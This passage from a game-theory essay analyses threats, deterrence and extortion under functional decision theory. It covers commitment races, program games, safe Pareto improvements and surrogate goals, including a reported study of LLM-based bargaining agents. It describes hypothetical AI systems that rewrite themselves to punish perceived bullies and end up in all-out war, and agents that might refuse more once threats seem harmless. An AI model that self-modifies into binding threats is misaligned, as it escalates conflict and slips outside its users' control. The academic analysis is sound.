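Another possible test is whether people who comply with a threat keep their fair share, which avoids the question of who moved first. *Blackmail nukes and the prisoners dilemma* writes threats in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma as policies, a method it credits to Yudkowsky. A Baron blackmails a Countess if his policy is to defect when she cooperates and press Nuke when she does anything else. If he instead cooperated when she cooperated, and still pressed Nuke otherwise, he would be deterring her from defecting. He would nuke her in the same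 circumstances under both policies, but with Topper's payoffs, she would get 7 by complying with the deterrent and only 1 by complying with the blackmail.

This test matches most people's intuitions better than the others, but only because it assumes a standard of fairness, which FDT doesn't supply. If the poor man believes that the rich woman owes him the money, he will think that she departed from a fair division by keeping it, and see his threat as a deterrent against theft.

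*Factors of extortion scenarios* offers a practical explanation of why people accept retaliation but condemn extortion. Most people benefit if others can retaliate, because this encourages cooperation, whereas extortion harms most people. Suppose someone has an even chance of being the attacker or the defender. If deterrence works, she gets 0 in either role. If defenders always absorb attacks, she gains 20 as the attacker or loses 100 as the defender, for an average of −40. She would therefore want defenders to retaliate.

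If a sum of money is worth the same to both sides, extorting it transfers it without any gain on average, and people lose whenever an extortionist carries out his threat or a victim pays for protection. This is a reason to treat extortion differently from deterrence, and it doesn't require first deciding who owns what.

It doesn't always separate deterrence from a threat that should be ignored, however. Someone with an even chance of being the rich woman or the poor man would get 40 on average if the rich woman paid, and 0 if there was no threat. Before knowing her role, she might approve of the extortion, because the money does the poor man more good than it does the rich woman. The gain is 40, as in the attack game, because the payoffs in the two games differ only in where zero is set.

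The essay suggests that updateless agents might sometimes judge threats from this impartial standpoint. An agent might refrain from extortion even after learning that she was the one who could profit from it, but only if her decision were closely enough linked to the decisions of people who might threaten her. A defender can't assume that her attacker reasons as she does.

### Can a defender do without the distinction?

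A defender who follows FDT can choose her response to a threat by asking how the other side's behaviour depends on her policy, without first deciding whether the threat is legitimate. She refuses to pay an extortionist who leaves refusers alone, and she retaliates because responsive attackers leave retaliators alone. If an extortionist damaged the property of everyone who refused, whatever he had predicted, she would do better to pay him and lose 20 than to refuse and lose 50, unless he had adopted that policy because he expected people like her to pay.

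"Ignore threats" is a rule of thumb for dealing with people who won't threaten someone who won't give in. A defender can consistently follow it and still threaten attackers who are known to heed threats. But she can't claim that every rational agent ignores threats and also count on a rational attacker to heed hers.

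## What if the attacker also chooses a policy in order to be predicted?

So far, only the defender has chosen a policy taking into account that it will be predicted, while the attacker has been either responsive or unresponsive. But an attacker who understands FDT can reason the same way. If the defender can predict him too, he might decide to attack no matter how he predicts she will respond, expecting her to see that retaliation would be useless and choose not to retaliate.

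### Two stable pairs of policies

Suppose that each side chooses between two policies and can foresee the other's choice. The table gives the defender's payoff first.

| | Attacker is responsive | Attacker strikes regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Defender retaliates | 0, 0 | −110, −30 |
| Defender absorbs | −100, 20 | −100, 20 |

A pair of policies is stable if neither side would do better by changing only its own. Deterrence, where the defender retaliates and the attacker is responsive, is stable because she would fall from 0 to −100 by switching to absorbing, and he would fall from 0 to −30 by striking regardless. Surrender, where he strikes regardless and she absorbs, is also stable because she would fall from −100 to −110 by retaliating, and he can't do better than the 20 he already gets.

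Deterrence and surrender are the two Nash equilibria of the original attack game. Backward induction eliminates deterrence, which leaves surrender as the only accepted solution. A defender who follows FDT rejects that argument, so deterrence becomes possible again, but surrender remains possible too.

The defender prefers deterrence and the attacker prefers surrender. If she retaliates and he strikes regardless, each hoping that the other will give way, she gets −110 and he gets −30. Both would do better in either stable pair.

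This is much like the game of Chicken, except that in Chicken two drivers who both swerve get a middling result. Here, if the attacker and the defender are both willing to give way, he predicts that she will absorb the attack rather than retaliate, so he attacks, and she loses as much as she would to a stubborn attacker.

Whichever policy the defender has chosen, the attacker does at least as well by being responsive as by striking regardless, and against a retaliator his payoff is 30 higher. Striking regardless is therefore weakly dominated, and some game theorists would rule it out, which would leave deterrence as the only solution. The attacker can reply that this comparison holds her policy fixed, whereas he strikes regardless in order to change it. A defender who follows FDT can't easily object, since she justifies retaliation in the same way.

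### Why FDT does not choose between them

In the defender's graph, arrows lead from the output of her decision function to the attacker's prediction and then to his decision, so he stays away if her output is "retaliate". The attacker can draw a graph in which arrows lead from his output to her prediction of him and then to her policy, so she absorbs the strike without retaliating if his output is "strike regardless". Each has applied FDT correctly to their own graph.

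The two graphs can't be combined, because if her policy depended on his and his depended on hers, the arrows would form a loop. The do operator requires a graph without loops. Yudkowsky and Soares's equation takes the graph as given. That works in Newcomb's problem, which specifies who predicts whom, but here the attacker and the defender disagree about who is predicting whom.

Yudkowsky and Soares expected problems with several agents to be where it matters whether an agent varies single acts or whole policies. The attack game must now be analyzed in terms of whole policies, because a responsive attacker and one who strikes regardless both attack an absorber and differ only in what they would do if they predicted retaliation. But comparing policies doesn't settle which one either side should choose, because each policy in a stable pair is a best reply to the other.

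The problem remains even if both sides follow FDT and know it. The ten voters in Yudkowsky and Soares's example can coordinate because they all want the same result, but the attacker and the defender want different ones. To work out what would happen if FDT recommended that attackers strike regardless, the attacker has to know what it would then recommend to defenders. The defender has the same problem with the roles reversed.

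Better prediction may not help either. If the defender simulates the attacker in full, her simulation must include him simulating her, which includes her simulating him, and so on without end. One of them has to choose a policy before finishing the prediction. Whoever does so may gain, because the other can then take that policy as given and adapt to it.

### A rock with "$9" painted on it

A well-known illustration uses the Ultimatum Game with $10 to divide. The proposer is replaced by a rock with "$9" painted on it, which represents a demand that the responder cannot change. She gets $1 if she accepts and nothing if she refuses, so she accepts, and whoever put the rock there collects $9. A proposer who thought hard about what she would accept might have got only $5, so he would do well to become more like a rock, or to send one in his place. Companies do something similar when they assign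 complaints to staff who have no authority to give refunds.

An attacker who strikes regardless is a rock of this kind. He gets 20 from any defender who adapts to him.

The responder can remove the advantage by treating the rock as she would treat a person who made the same demand. Under Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers, she accepts the $1 with a probability just under 5/9, so the rock's owner earns slightly less on average than from an even split. The drawback is that she turns down the dollar nearly half the time, even though refusing can't change what is painted on the rock.

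The attacker can make the same argument about the defender. If he gives way because she is committed to retaliating, he encourages other defenders to make the same commitment, so perhaps he should attack her often enough to make it unprofitable. In general, the target of a threat and the person making it must both decide whether to let their own policy depend on the other's. Each has an equally good reason not to, because people who foresee this in a target won't bother to threaten her, and targets who foresee it in a threatener won't bother to resist. If both follow this reasoning, the target resists and the threatener carries out the threat.

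In such cases, FDT recommends different actions depending on whom the agent expects to meet. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, an FDT agent defects, since the rock will cooperate anyway. She would cooperate with the rock only if enough of the other players she might meet refuse to cooperate with anyone who defects against rocks.

The attacker's choice of policy similarly depends on the mix of defenders. Some would retaliate against anyone, even an attacker they knew they couldn't deter. Others retaliate only against attackers who would be deterred by it. If the attacker strikes regardless and can't tell the two kinds apart, he comes out ahead unless more than 40% of defenders are of the first kind. Retaliating only because it might deter him is therefore not enough to deter him, since a defender with no other reason to retaliate will stop if he is determined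 to strike.

### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) describes what happens when both sides understand this. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's earlier bad behaviour created their options. He calls them bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and give in to anyone whose threat is credible. When two of them meet, the first to commit gets its way, like a driver in Chicken who throws out his steering wheel.

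According to Kokotajlo, an agent gives way to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, so the agent that commits "first" in this sense may be the one that decides later by the clock. Suppose the defender settles her policy in spring and the attacker settles his in autumn. If she correctly predicted in spring that he would strike regardless, that prediction may have led her to give way to a commitment he hadn't made yet. If he never thought about her at all, he wins the race despite deciding six months later.

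Both agents would benefit from learning more about each other before they commit, but each can gain by committing while it still knows little. If both do this, the result can be disastrous. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory for a little while and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. They use different formulas for a fair bargain, so each regards some of the other's reasonable demands as bullying. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

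An agent that uses FDT is still in this race. Kokotajlo writes that going updateless is like making a bunch of commitments at once, and that the agent has to decide how long to think before doing so. When he first heard of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

The attacker may strike and the defender retaliate even though each acts sensibly on their own beliefs. With the usual payoffs, the attacker should commit to striking if he thinks the defender is more than 60% likely to give way, and she should commit to retaliating if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that he will give way. Suppose he puts her chance of giving way at 70% and she puts his at 50%. Both then commit, because he expects to gain 5 on average and she expects to lose 55 on average, compared with 100 if she gives way. In fact, he loses 30 and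 she loses 110.

The defender needs far less confidence than the attacker does, and this might persuade him that she will hold out. But her advantage depends on c, the amount she loses by retaliating. If c is above 150, she needs more confidence than he does. In any case, FDT has no rule that the side needing less confidence should win.

Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to understand commitment races could enter them, because they face pressure to commit before they have done their best thinking. He also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people can't bind themselves at will, while an AI system might do so by altering its code, and that people do make brutal threats, especially where there is no government. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

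The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) originally argued that an agent can resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it has committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now makes a weaker claim, that if both sides race and their commitments conflict only slightly, the proposed solution should keep the conflict from growing into a disaster. In the attack game, committing before simulating the attacker would protect the defender from being swayed by an attacker who strikes regardless, but an attacker who did the same would commit without learning that she retaliates.

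Another possible remedy is a waiting period. Commitments become binding only after a fixed time, and each side may withdraw its own after seeing what the other has done. This gives both sides a chance to notice that their commitments conflict, but it may start a new race over who has to withdraw.

### Programs that read each other's code

The dispute over who is predicting whom would be easier to settle if both sides could show exactly how they decide. Game theorists study this in program games, where each player submits a computer program to decide for them, and each program can read the other before acting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different one, since the other player's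 program would then defect. The code specifies how the two choices depend on each other, so identifying that dependence doesn't require a theory of impossible suppositions.

A single extra space would spoil the match, so later designs look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. But even perfect transparency would leave the attack game with too many solutions. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes the general result that, with commitments of this kind, any achievable combination of payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least what she could guarantee for herself. The defender can guarantee −100 by absorbing, and the attacker can guarantee 0 by staying away. Deterrence and surrender both qualify, as does an arrangement in which he attacks one time in ten and she puts up with it, which gives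 her −10 and him 2 on average. The players still have to agree on which of these outcomes their programs will enforce.

The programs could at least repair a collision. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that "renegotiate". They first compute what the players' default programs would do, then replace the result if another would be better for both players.

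To preserve deterrence, the programs can reduce only the defender's loss from a collision, and must leave the attacker's loss at 30. If they instead changed every collision from −110 for her and −30 for him to 0 for both, he could strike regardless and get 20 from absorbers and 0 from retaliators. Her readiness to retaliate would then no longer deter him.

### Policies that depend on how the other side came to its own

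The defender could also base her policy on why an attacker strikes regardless of her response. She could absorb attacks from those who never considered whether she would retaliate, and retaliate against those who made themselves unresponsive because they expected defenders to give way.

For example, suppose that a tenth of attackers are unresponsive by nature and the rest will become unresponsive if they benefit from it. They foresee the defender's policy perfectly, and she can tell the two groups apart.

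| What she does to attackers who strike regardless | Average loss if c = 10 | Average loss if c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbs every attack | 100 | 100 |
| Retaliates against all of them | 11 | 110 |
| Retaliates only against those who chose to be unresponsive | 10 | 10 |

If she absorbs every attack by someone she can't deter, all attackers will make themselves impossible to deter. If she retaliates against all of them, only those who are naturally impossible to deter will attack, and her retaliation against them is wasted. This hardly matters when she loses 10 by retaliating, but when she loses 1,000, being able to tell these attackers from those who chose to be impossible to deter cuts her average loss from 100 to 10.

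Every attacker would like to pass for a natural one. An attacker who changed himself might hide the evidence or arrange to forget the change. If the defender can't tell him from a natural attacker, she has to treat both kinds alike.

The attacker can also use the same rule, and give way only to defenders who didn't become retaliators in order to influence him. He would then leave a naturally vengeful defender alone but attack one who retaliates because FDT recommends it. If each side refuses to yield to a policy that the other adopted for strategic reasons, their payoffs are again −110 and −30.

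They could avoid this if each rewarded the other for choosing a policy that leads to the best combined result. Their combined payoff is 0 for deterrence and −80 for surrender, so by this standard the attacker should give way. But he would have to accept the standard, even though it leaves him 20 worse off.

### Making a collision less harmful

If the two sides can't agree on who should give way, they may still be able to agree on what happens if neither does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld start from the problem that players may disagree about how the game would go by default. In Chicken, each driver might expect the other to swerve, and then neither wants to settle it with a coin toss. Even a driver who privately expected to lose would have a reason to claim otherwise.

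The players can avoid the disagreement with a safe Pareto improvement. Before playing, they commit to a different game with the same strategic structure, in which every outcome is at least as good for everyone as the corresponding outcome in the original. They should then expect to play the new game as they would have played the original, and neither has to specify how they would have played it.

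In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, two players who both dare get −9 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both swerve they get 3 each. The second player could also concede, but that gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so without an agreement he never would. The players agree to announce "dare" or "swerve" and to let the two announcements determine what they really do. If the first announces "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both announce "dare", a random draw decides whether they really dare or really swerve, and they get −2 each on average. Under the agreement, every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, which is never worse than v because nobody can get more than 5 unless the second player concedes.

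The attacker and the defender could make a similar contract if a court would enforce it and everything they care about could be measured in money. They would announce their policies, but no one would attack. If the policies would have led to an attack without retaliation, the defender pays the attacker 20. If they would have led to an attack with retaliation, the attacker destroys 30 of his own money and the defender destroys 22 of hers.

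| What the announced policies lead to | Original game: defender, attacker | Under the contract: defender, attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Attack, defender absorbs | −100, 20 | −20, 20 |
| Attack, defender retaliates | −110, −30 | −22, −30 |

The attacker's payoffs stay the same and all of hers are a fifth of what they were, so neither has a reason to choose differently. The contract makes her destroy 22 because if a collision lost her less than 20, she would rather have one than pay him, and he wouldn't sign a contract that made her so much more willing to retaliate. Sauerberg and Oesterheld likewise find, to their surprise, that the ability to destroy one's own money can allow improvements that are otherwise impossible.

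He gains nothing from this contract, though, so he may not bother to sign it. She can't simply pay him to sign, because the fee would leave her worse off if deterrence would have worked anyway.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest having an outside party buy a security whose value depends on the announcements. The two sides could promise an investor 80 if the announcements lead to an absorbed attack and 140 if they lead to retaliation, which are the amounts they jointly save by not really fighting. They would divide these payments so that each ends up with their original payoff, and share the price the investor pays in advance, so both gain whatever happens. The investor should worry that the two sides have secretly agreed to announce peace, which would make the security worthless. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that improvements with an outside party exist in nearly every game, except those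 in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

These schemes assume that people play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. That is plausible for ideally rational players, but a real defender might give in more readily when giving in means writing a cheque than when it means suffering an attack. The schemes also require binding contracts, which the original attack game does not include.

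### Threatening something harmless

An agent can arrange a safer substitute on its own by adopting a surrogate goal. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could instruct his agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead and is just as likely to get her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

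Bob doesn't have to work out whether Alice's threat would have succeeded. Unlike a commitment never to give in, the surrogate goal also leaves her no worse off. But she has to believe that his agent cares about both threats equally, and even then she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could encourage her to switch by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but she might overlook the surrogate, and then he would have changed his agent's behaviour without diverting the threat.

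In the attack game, a surrogate goal would protect the attacker, since retaliation is the threat. He could let an agent decide whether to attack, and make it as averse to some harmless gesture as to 50 of real harm. The gesture would leave the defender 10 worse off and would deter the agent as well as retaliation does. If the agent attacked anyway, the attacker would escape the real harm. The defender can't protect herself in the same way, because an attacker who takes something worth 20 to him isn't trying to influence her and has no use for a substitute.

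Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents built on language models could respond to surrogate threats as they respond to ordinary ones. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat to burn money that would be equally costly to carry out. Training the model on examples worked much better than just explaining the surrogate goal to it. So did having the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and respond to the translation in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogates. With these two methods, the model's responses to surrogate threats matched its responses to ordinary ones about equally well, and the translation method had the fewest side effects on its behaviour elsewhere.

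Oesterheld and colleagues kept the last step separate partly because a model that can identify a threat as a surrogate may refuse more often, since refusing will do its user no real harm. This repeats the defender's problem. Once Alice has threatened to burn her money, Bob's agent would do best to ignore her, but if she can predict that it will, she will threaten him with the advertisements instead.
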